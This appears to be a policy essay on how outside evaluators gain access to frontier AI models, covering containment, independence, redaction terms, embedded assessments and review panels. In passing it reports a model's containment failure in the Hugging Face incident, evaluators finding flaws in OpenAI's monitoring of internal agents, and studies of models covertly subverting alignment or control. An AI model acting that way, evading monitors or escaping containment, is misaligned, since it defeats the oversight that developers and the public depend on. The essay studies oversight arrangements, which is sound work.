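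The RUSI framework, published two months before Anthropic's disclosure, mostly does not address this danger. Hurel and colleagues distinguish between attacks by people, accidental failures and misbehaviour by the model itself, and concentrate on the first two. Their controls include sandboxed fine-tuning and a protocol for unexpected discoveries, but an evaluator with screened staff, hardware keys and an excellent data-destruction policy could still connect a model that is good at hacking to the open internet.

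Evidence of containment would have to be specific to the proposed test. A researcher testing a model on a simulated power-station control network could submit a diagram of the network, a list of every outside connection it allows, and the name of the person who will watch the run and can stop it. An engineer who didn't build the network could then run an ordinary program inside it that tries to reach outside systems, including a harmless server set up as a target. If the program gets through, or if nobody notices it trying, the test isn't ready. The engineer would have to repeat the check after every change to the network, because a single new connection can undo the isolation.

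Few university groups have the machines or staff to run a test network that could contain a cyberattack. The host could provide one, which would also make the checking easier because one team of engineers could maintain it for everybody. Many projects don't need such a network. A researcher who reads a model's activations while it answers written questions gives it no tools, so she shouldn't have to prove that she could contain an attack.

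Containment failures also affect evaluators who had no part in them. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. This was a reasonable precaution, but it stopped outsiders from testing the cyber ability that had just caused the problem.

### Independence from the developer

The simplest threat to independence is money. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Even an honest AI evaluator can feel similar pressure if she knows that the developer will choose who gets the next contract.

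As of 2025, METR took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relied on donations, though companies gave it free access to models and computing credits. This means no developer can threaten METR's income by cancelling a contract. But METR also needs access to the models, which developers control. It therefore still worried about future invitations, and that worry influenced the Hugging Face report.

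A ban on payment would also favour groups with wealthy donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a growing field. According to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It states in each public report which arrangement applied, and it never accepts payment that depends on the result. Readers can then take the payment into account, although disclosure doesn't make the evaluator less dependent on it.

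Companies could instead pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press proposes a pool that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would help start. This would give each developer less influence over its evaluator, but developers as a group might still influence the fund. Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory fees and a separate administrator, which no company or evaluator would help run, to choose, assign and pay evaluators. An evaluator then couldn't win another contract from the same developer by writing a lenient report. The plan needs legislation, and developers would have to pay the fees and give up choosing their evaluators.

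Shareholdings are easier to deal with. Under AEF-1, a 2025 standard written by evaluation organisations, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own direct equity in it. Applicants can sign a declaration of their shareholdings, though outsiders cannot easily check a private company's list of shareholders. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the rule covers only the company being evaluated. Someone with shares in a competitor has a reason to slant a report against the company being evaluated, so the declaration should cover competitors too.

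An evaluator has a subtler conflict of interest if it also sells the developer help with fixing the faults it finds, because it has a motive to stay on good terms. Kalkar and colleagues would ban such services, as American law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor.

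Staff also move between developers and evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a cooling-off period before a developer's former employee can audit, and another before an auditor can take a job at a company she has just audited. Applicants can prove their employment history fairly easily, but people who have just left a developer often understand its models best, and the field is small. Barring them only from auditing their former employer's models would lose much less expertise than barring them from all auditing.

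Developers can also use independence as an excuse to exclude critics. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not begin with a preferred finding, but that neutrality doesn't require having no opinions. A developer could cite the first point to reject anyone who has publicly called its model unsafe, and the paper admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure ideological conflicts. Checking the critic's method would be fairer. If she records her tests and what would count as a bad result before she starts, readers can judge her findings whatever she thought of the company.

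### The purpose of the project

Even a skilled and honest researcher needs a reason for the access she wants. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. An oversight body would then decide whether the request was proportionate. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly expects researchers to justify the platform data they request. The power-station researcher could easily justify fine-tuning, but would find it harder to justify access to an unrelated model's training data.

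Hurel and colleagues leave need-to-know approval to the developer alone. The developer could then refuse a project on the grounds that it doesn't need the access, when it really objects to the likely findings. They also have the developer review the pattern of the evaluator's queries, which could catch someone who promised to study hiring bias and then asked for malware. But honest research often changes direction too, and the review could expose the private test questions that OpenMined's enclaves were built to hide. Kalkar and colleagues' approach suits exploratory work better. The evaluator records and justifies each change to the plan, and reports the tests she planned separately from those she added later.

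OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, admits people for one purpose. It vets cybersecurity researchers' identity and trustworthiness, then gives them more permissive models for defensive work. The power-station researcher might well qualify, and the model would then refuse fewer of her requests, but she wouldn't get activations or find out whether the model recognises tests. Hurel and colleagues note that the programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given approved researchers free API credits, which make ordinary access cheaper but don't give researchers any further access to the models.

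### Who decides under the written standards

AEF-1 is mainly a set of working conditions for evaluators. SecureBio's account of how it follows the standard covers sufficient access, conflicts of interest, control over analysis, clear reporting and protection of sensitive information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the founding members of the forum behind AEF-1, including METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. Established evaluators thus wrote rules that others may use to judge newcomers. They know the work, but they are the least likely to notice a requirement that a newcomer couldn't meet.

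California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a companion law, SB 813, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent", but the law names no authority to decide who qualifies.

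| Standard or programme | Status | What it checks about the evaluator | Who decides on admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurel and colleagues' framework | Proposal, May 2026 | Staff screening, security, need for access | The developer, under a contract with the evaluator |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary, 2025 | Conflicts of interest, control over analysis, disclosure | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to legal compliance, 2025 | Expertise, security, confidentiality; details still in preparation in June 2026 | The developer |
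| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal, January 2026 | Accreditation by level and specialty, finances, job moves | An accreditor would decide who is qualified |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration by 2029 | Registration with the state | Registration alone admits nobody |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Running since February 2026 | Identity and trustworthiness | OpenAI |

A register can do more than list names. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and campaign groups together, recommends that the bodies overseeing AI assurance also regularly assess members' skills and handle complaints and whistleblowing. That would help a developer or the public get rid of a bad evaluator, but it would do little for a good one whom developers ignore.

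Developers have rarely promised to admit outside evaluators. Under OpenAI's safety framework, outsiders test its safeguards if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and if good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this commitment at 25% for third-party replication of evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

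A refused applicant has hardly anywhere to appeal. Hurel and colleagues' controls don't include an appeals body. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator with binding powers, but only for disputes about what information an evaluator gets once appointed. For decisions about who qualifies, they point to ABET, an American body that accredits engineering degrees and has a formal appeals procedure. A similar procedure would protect an evaluator who was wrongly denied official status. It still wouldn't give the power-station researcher access, because she wants to investigate her own question and under their scheme the administrator assigns evaluations.

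### Testing without permission

A researcher whom the developer turns away can still test the public version of the model. But developers' terms often prohibit the prompts she needs, so she risks losing her account or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws: a legal promise not to sue them for this work, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for it.

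The technical promise probably matters more from day to day, because a lawsuit is expensive and attracts attention, while an automated system can close an account in the middle of a study. But attackers can also claim to be researchers, and their prompts may look identical to those of real researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair way to appeal suspensions. Either would move part of the decision about who is acting in good faith away from the developer's automatic filters.

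More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal when it came out. Some developers already protected security research, but with conditions. Meta and Anthropic, for instance, kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so she could follow every published rule and still not know whether she was protected until the company had read her results.

The EU Code has since turned part of the idea into a commitment. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data or endanger the public, and must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. However, the promise appears among the rules for evaluators whom the developer has selected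 for access, so it offers little to those the developer has turned away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Later proposals also mostly protect established evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing if auditors follow best practices. Hurel and colleagues list safe harbours among the terms of a contract between developer and evaluator. These conditions make it harder for an attacker to pose as a researcher, but they are least likely to protect students and critics without contracts, who need protection most.

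Even the full 2024 proposal would have given the power-station researcher only the access that customers have, which isn't enough to answer her question.

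## What admitted evaluators may see and publish

If a developer admits the power-station researcher, she still has to sign an agreement that sets which models she may study, whom she may talk to, how long she may stay, how much computing power she gets and what she may publish.

OpenAI had planned two days for the Hugging Face investigation, but the researchers from METR and Redwood Research needed six. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They still had too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, though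 they say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

Most people will see only what an evaluator publishes, so a useful test of any agreement is whether an unfavourable finding could reach the public, in what form and after how long. The Hugging Face investigation did fairly well on this test because its findings came out in a redacted report about six weeks after the attack.

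### Publishing by permission

Until recently, evaluators mostly needed the developer's permission to publish. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers. It said it reported their findings in its system cards (the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore decided which findings were relevant and wrote the summary.

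OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from testers' contracts. An evaluator could publish research only after OpenAI approved the text in writing, and the extracts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer. Everything an evaluator produced with a model was confidential if OpenAI hadn't released that model by the proposed publication date. If the power-station researcher had found a hidden ability in a model that only OpenAI's staff used, all her results would have been confidential. One extract ended confidentiality for most information after two years but protected trade secrets for as long as they remained trade secrets.

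The terms of the agreement were confidential too, so an evaluator who thought them unfair couldn't freely explain them to readers. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that came out after such reviews. Those reports are evidence that evaluators could publish, but readers can't tell from them what OpenAI changed or blocked.

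In June 2026, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It disclosed this requirement in the post, along with the standard non-disclosure agreement it had signed (METR, 2026). Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but a communications department mostly protects a company's reputation, which makes it an odd choice to review a safety evaluation.

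That summer METR and Redwood accepted terms that were worse in one respect. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, in which each organisation sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

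A delay of some weeks is reasonable when a report describes security holes, because the company needs time to close them. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The silence about redactions is harder to justify, because readers of this summary couldn't tell that something was missing and so didn't know to be careful.

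Evaluators had already obtained better terms elsewhere. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in both full and redacted form, and commented publicly on Anthropic's redaction decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This statement reveals no secrets and lets readers judge how far they can rely on the published evidence.

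### The argument over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed beyond that point.

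Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that bars evaluators from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms their main point about new evaluators.

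The companies fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have the developer's staff observe the evaluators as they work. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule applies to individuals, METR can send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, but if it covers whole organisations, each developer could keep its competitors from using one of the few experienced evaluators.

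Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole an API key from METR in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the episode helps explain why developers insist that evaluators use developer-owned laptops.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that experiments on unreleased models would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying similar questions has, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

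The requests depend on one another. An evaluator with excellent access may still miss a problem that any engineer on the team could have told her about, and an engineer may keep quiet with a manager in the room. If the developer can withhold the report, it can release the next model before anyone reads about the problem in the current one. METR wanted the right to say whether a developer had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, but it did not insist on publishing everything. This seems realistic, since no developer is likely to give up redaction altogether.

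### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements the next day. Reuters describes three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
3. In the highest tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR was the only one there.

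SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. If SecureBio concludes that Anthropic has underestimated the danger, the public will hear about it only if Anthropic approves the text. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, so SecureBio also has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

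Anthropic requires approval of new evaluators' reports on the grounds that newcomers are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship. New evaluators probably do make more mistakes, but Anthropic could use a right to comment on drafts to catch factual errors and a right to redact to protect secrets. Approval adds only the power to stop a report that is accurate and contains no secrets.

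METR's terms are much better. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

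CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. According to a later Reuters story, METR can't see such material at all. Customer data and privileged information will rarely matter for judging a model, but architecture might, because it can affect how easily people can follow the model's reasoning. If those details are withheld, METR could find that a new model is harder to monitor but be unable to examine or explain the cause.

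Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is, since a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors.

### The first assessment

A difficult case tested the terms within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

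The redaction right METR describes is also much broader than the one in the October announcement. It covered "any non-public information" in the post, and nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. This assessment may have had its own terms, but if it didn't, the categories named in the announcement offered less protection than they seemed to.

Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That's believable, because evidence of how a company uses AI to speed up its research can also help competitors do the same. One of Reuters' sources had warned of this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk. Anthropic might have cut far less from a report on whether a model deceives its users.

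METR handled the gaps about as well as it could. It disclosed that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says that this table and other descriptions in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument they must take on trust.

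However, they must take a lot on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. More people should examine evidence like that. A sceptical economist might have interpreted the figures differently, but she can't see them, so she can only decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

METR's conclusions still reached the public quickly. Its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report took longer. The review of the chapter on misalignment (models acting against their developer's or users' intentions) appeared on 20 October, and the review of the automated research chapter followed on 5 November. Readers of the report had only Anthropic's account for at least seven weeks, until the first review appeared.

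### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which makes tools for interpreting model internals. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length. The dates in the table assume that work began as soon as the assessors announced it, so the actual dates may be later.

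| Assessor | What it examines | Time | How an unfavourable finding could reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, so until at least mid-March 2027 | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) | A first phase; a second assessment, on monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | A report on that run, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
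| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for alignment after training | Six weeks, so until at least late December 2026; about eight more intended for early 2027 | A report without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | A continuing collaboration | Published lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

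Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, which is a fair description because the project's main purpose is to help the company debug its own models.

METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for within the training run. But OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR could do excellent work and still miss misbehavior by OpenAI's agents in a smaller run or an internal product.

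OpenAI also supplies the computing for Apollo's and Transluce's experiments. The agreements entitle the assessors to what they need for independent testing, but they still have to get it from the company they are testing. An evaluator who wants to repeat an expensive experiment because the first result looked bad may have to ask OpenAI for the computing.

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their alignment or control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, share results of training runs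 with the available reasoning and rewards, and let the team query versions of a model saved during training.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Similarly, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the finding.

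This rule is good but will be hard to enforce. Almost any damaging evidence about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI will nearly always have a permitted reason to remove it. Apollo relies instead on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights. It can publicly explain the conditions of its work, say which questions it couldn't assess, and describe how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo's agreement improves on the contracts that OpenAI published in 2025, which required their terms to be kept confidential.

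### What an employee says over lunch

Some of the most useful information in a company is never written down. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that her team switched off a monitoring tool for a week because it kept crashing. Apollo cannot publish this based on the conversation alone. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the tool's logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, which here means a formal company statement, not hardware attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

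There are decent reasons for the rule. The engineer may be wrong or repeating gossip from another team, and she will probably talk more freely if her remarks don't go straight into a public report. But when the logs don't exist, or OpenAI withholds them on security grounds, the company decides whether the public learns what its employee said. Readers would find out only that the company had refused to confirm something, which is a much weaker finding.

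Apollo also needs to speak to the right employees. It can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses whom it may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about her managers' decision would then risk those managers learning that she had gone to the assessors, so she may well decide not to.

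### Employee-like access

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers say the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover Anthropic's own practices.

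Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. A spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about what they have learned informally.

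ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September. The accord is an easier commitment to meet because it calls for independent evaluation without saying how to conduct it.

The critics are right that the programme falls short of the promised employee-like access. Few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues, and OpenAI's reply defends the programme without really claiming that it offers such access. Whether these limits spoil the assessments depends on what evaluators are looking for. Apollo wants to know if training rewards subversion, which requires training data, saved versions of the model and records of its reasoning. It should get all of these for selected models, which is far more than most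 evaluators had in 2025. Slack and open conversation matter more for finding problems outside the agreed scope, the kind the public has most reason to worry about after the Hugging Face incident.

### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Journal's report and OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures.

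Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details of what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real cause was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property and says the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

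OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. It also said that its decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company wasn't more specific about what the three had done.

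Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't discuss for legal reasons, or it may have used its confidentiality rules to remove inconvenient critics. Either way, the effect on embedded assessors could be much the same. Employees who talk to them now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about handling information, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would burden the company very little, and without them a cautious employee will tell an assessor less than the agreement allows.

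Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept METR among the four assessors it announced in November, but with a narrower task than METR had wanted. A developer rarely needs to withdraw access openly, because short agreements expire on their own. Transluce's extra eight weeks in 2027 are so far only a shared intention, and if Transluce's first report is embarrassing, OpenAI can let the plan lapse.

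## How a panel that can overrule the developer would work

OpenAI can let its plans with Transluce lapse because it alone decides which evaluators it admits. People have proposed sharing that decision with outsiders since at least 2022, but most of these proposals leave the developer some way to refuse.

### Three proposals

In the earliest proposal, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford described a review board for research access to large general-purpose models. A developer would announce which models it was willing to open to researchers, and a researcher would send the board a short proposal. At least three reviewers would read it, one of them from the developer. The board's chairs would then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the project, and the developer would make the final decision.

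The board's decisions therefore wouldn't bind the developer. If the developer didn't follow a recommendation, the research community would know, and Liang and colleagues expected the reviewers' discussion to change some developers' minds. This could well work on a developer that refuses out of caution, but it would work less well on one that fears the result, because a little bad publicity for refusing a study may do it less harm than the study would.

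*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers' access programmes and found that applicants often couldn't tell how the developer chose among them. OpenAI, for example, took four to six weeks to process applications for free API credits and didn't reply to the people it turned down. The report's eighth recommendation is that developers should not have the final say on who gets privileged access. An independent body would instead vet researchers, distribute subsidised API access, and authorise deeper access to models, data and internal documents, before and after release.

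Harrington and Vermeulen describe a voluntary arrangement and a legal one. In the voluntary arrangement, developers would agree to work through an existing public body, such as the UK institute, or through a body funded by the industry. The body's decisions would bind a developer only as far as the developer had agreed. Harrington and Vermeulen think a law, which would also bind unwilling developers, may be necessary because developers had already been reluctant to give the UK institute models before release.

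OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* proposes using a hardware enclave to enforce a panel's decisions. A company loads its model into the enclave, which runs a job only if enough members of an agreed group approve. In one example, any two of the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee can approve a use, so the regulator and the committee could overrule the company once the model was inside. However, the company first has to load the model, "voluntarily or by some other means".

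OpenMined also imagines groups of millions in which any two people could approve a use. It argues that a closed model would then feel like an open one. The model would also be about as safe as an open one, since two attackers could approve each other's requests. OpenMined said at the time that the complete system didn't exist yet and might be ready for large-scale use in two to three years with enough investment.

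### Advisory, binding and enforceable panels

An advisory panel can only recommend. A binding panel makes decisions that the developer has promised to follow, normally in a contract. A developer that breaks the contract can be liable for damages, but it can usually withdraw when the contract ends. A legally enforceable panel gets its power from a statute, so the developer can't withdraw, and a regulator or court can punish the developer for refusing to follow the panel's decisions.

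| Proposal | Type of panel | Who has the last word | How the developer could still avoid a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Advisory | The developer | Reject it publicly |
| Harrington and Vermeulen, voluntary version | Binding on developers that agree to it | The independent body | Stay out or leave |
| Harrington and Vermeulen, legal version | Legally enforceable | A public body | Object on the grounds that the law allows |
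| OpenMined's two-of-three rule | Binding while the model is in the enclave | Any two of the three members | Never load the model |

Even a panel whose decisions are legally enforceable could be weak if its rules were carelessly written. A developer that can't veto a project may still be able to delay it for a year or have inconvenient panel members removed.

### Who sits on the panel and who pays them

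Liang and colleagues wanted board members from universities, industry and campaign groups who understood both the technology and its effects on society. They warned that nobody would trust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any could make unrealistic decisions. A panel that can overrule a developer should probably let the developer give evidence but not vote on access to its own model. The developer's competitors shouldn't vote either, since they might favour a study because it intrudes on a rival.

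If a single minister appointed the panel, it would depend on the government rather than the developer. Several bodies, such as a national academy of sciences, a research funder and a consumer organisation, could each appoint a member instead. Limiting members to one fixed term would also help, because members who can't be reappointed don't need to please whoever appointed them.

Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory fees and a separate administrator for evaluators. The same arrangement could fund the panel, as long as members are paid the same amount whatever they decide. Unpaid members would probably read applications slowly, and the panel would fill up with people whose employers could spare them.

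### What an application contains

Liang and colleagues suggest that an application need only be two or three pages long. The researcher would explain her question, why it matters and what she would learn if the project succeeded. She would state the type of access and amount of computing she needed, describe possible harms, and mention any similar applications to other developers. Results from a smaller model would strengthen her case. Reviewers would consider the work's scientific merit, its importance and the plan for avoiding harm, and could negotiate with her over the access.

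A student could write such an application in a few days. A project like the power-station study would also need a containment plan and a list of the results that should leave the enclave. The panel could ask for these only when a project involves fine-tuning or dangerous tests.

The developer has to see an application to object to it, which could expose the researcher's private test questions before the study begins. The researcher should be able to put those questions in a sealed annex that only the panel can read. Harrington and Vermeulen add that some researchers need continuing access to monitor a model over time, so applications shouldn't always have to describe a single finished project.

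### Grounds for objecting

Harrington and Vermeulen point to the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of how to limit a developer's reasons for refusing. Under the Act, a social media platform can resist a request only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. For AI, the second ground would cover almost everything, because the weights, the architecture and most internal documents are confidential.

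Under a narrower rule, a developer objecting to a project would have to show what danger remains despite the enclave's protections and propose the smallest change to the project that would remove it. The developer could also object that the law forbids the access, for instance under export controls. It couldn't object that the researcher has criticised it before, that its own staff have already answered the question, or that the result might embarrass it.

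Someone other than the developer has to rule on the objection. The panel can do this if an engineer advises it on which details are really sensitive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has a procedure for a similar problem, companies' claims that documents are confidential in cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before the Commission makes a final decision. A panel could use nearly the same procedure for objections to access.

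### Deadlines and silence

Models change quickly, so a slow approval can be no more useful than a refusal. For most projects, it seems reasonable to give the developer ten working days to object and the panel another ten to decide, with more time for dangerous projects.

The rules also have to cover missed deadlines. If the developer doesn't respond in time, the panel should assume it has no objection, because otherwise the developer could block a project by ignoring it. But applicants shouldn't get access automatically when the panel is late, because during a backlog someone could be admitted without anyone having read their application. Substitute members could take over late cases.

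Substitutes are more important than they sound. If a panel of five needs three approvals, a missing member has the same effect as one who votes no. Suppose that each member would approve a sound application with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. With $n$ members taking part, the chance of at least three approvals is

$$P(n) = \sum_{k=3}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{\,n-k}$$

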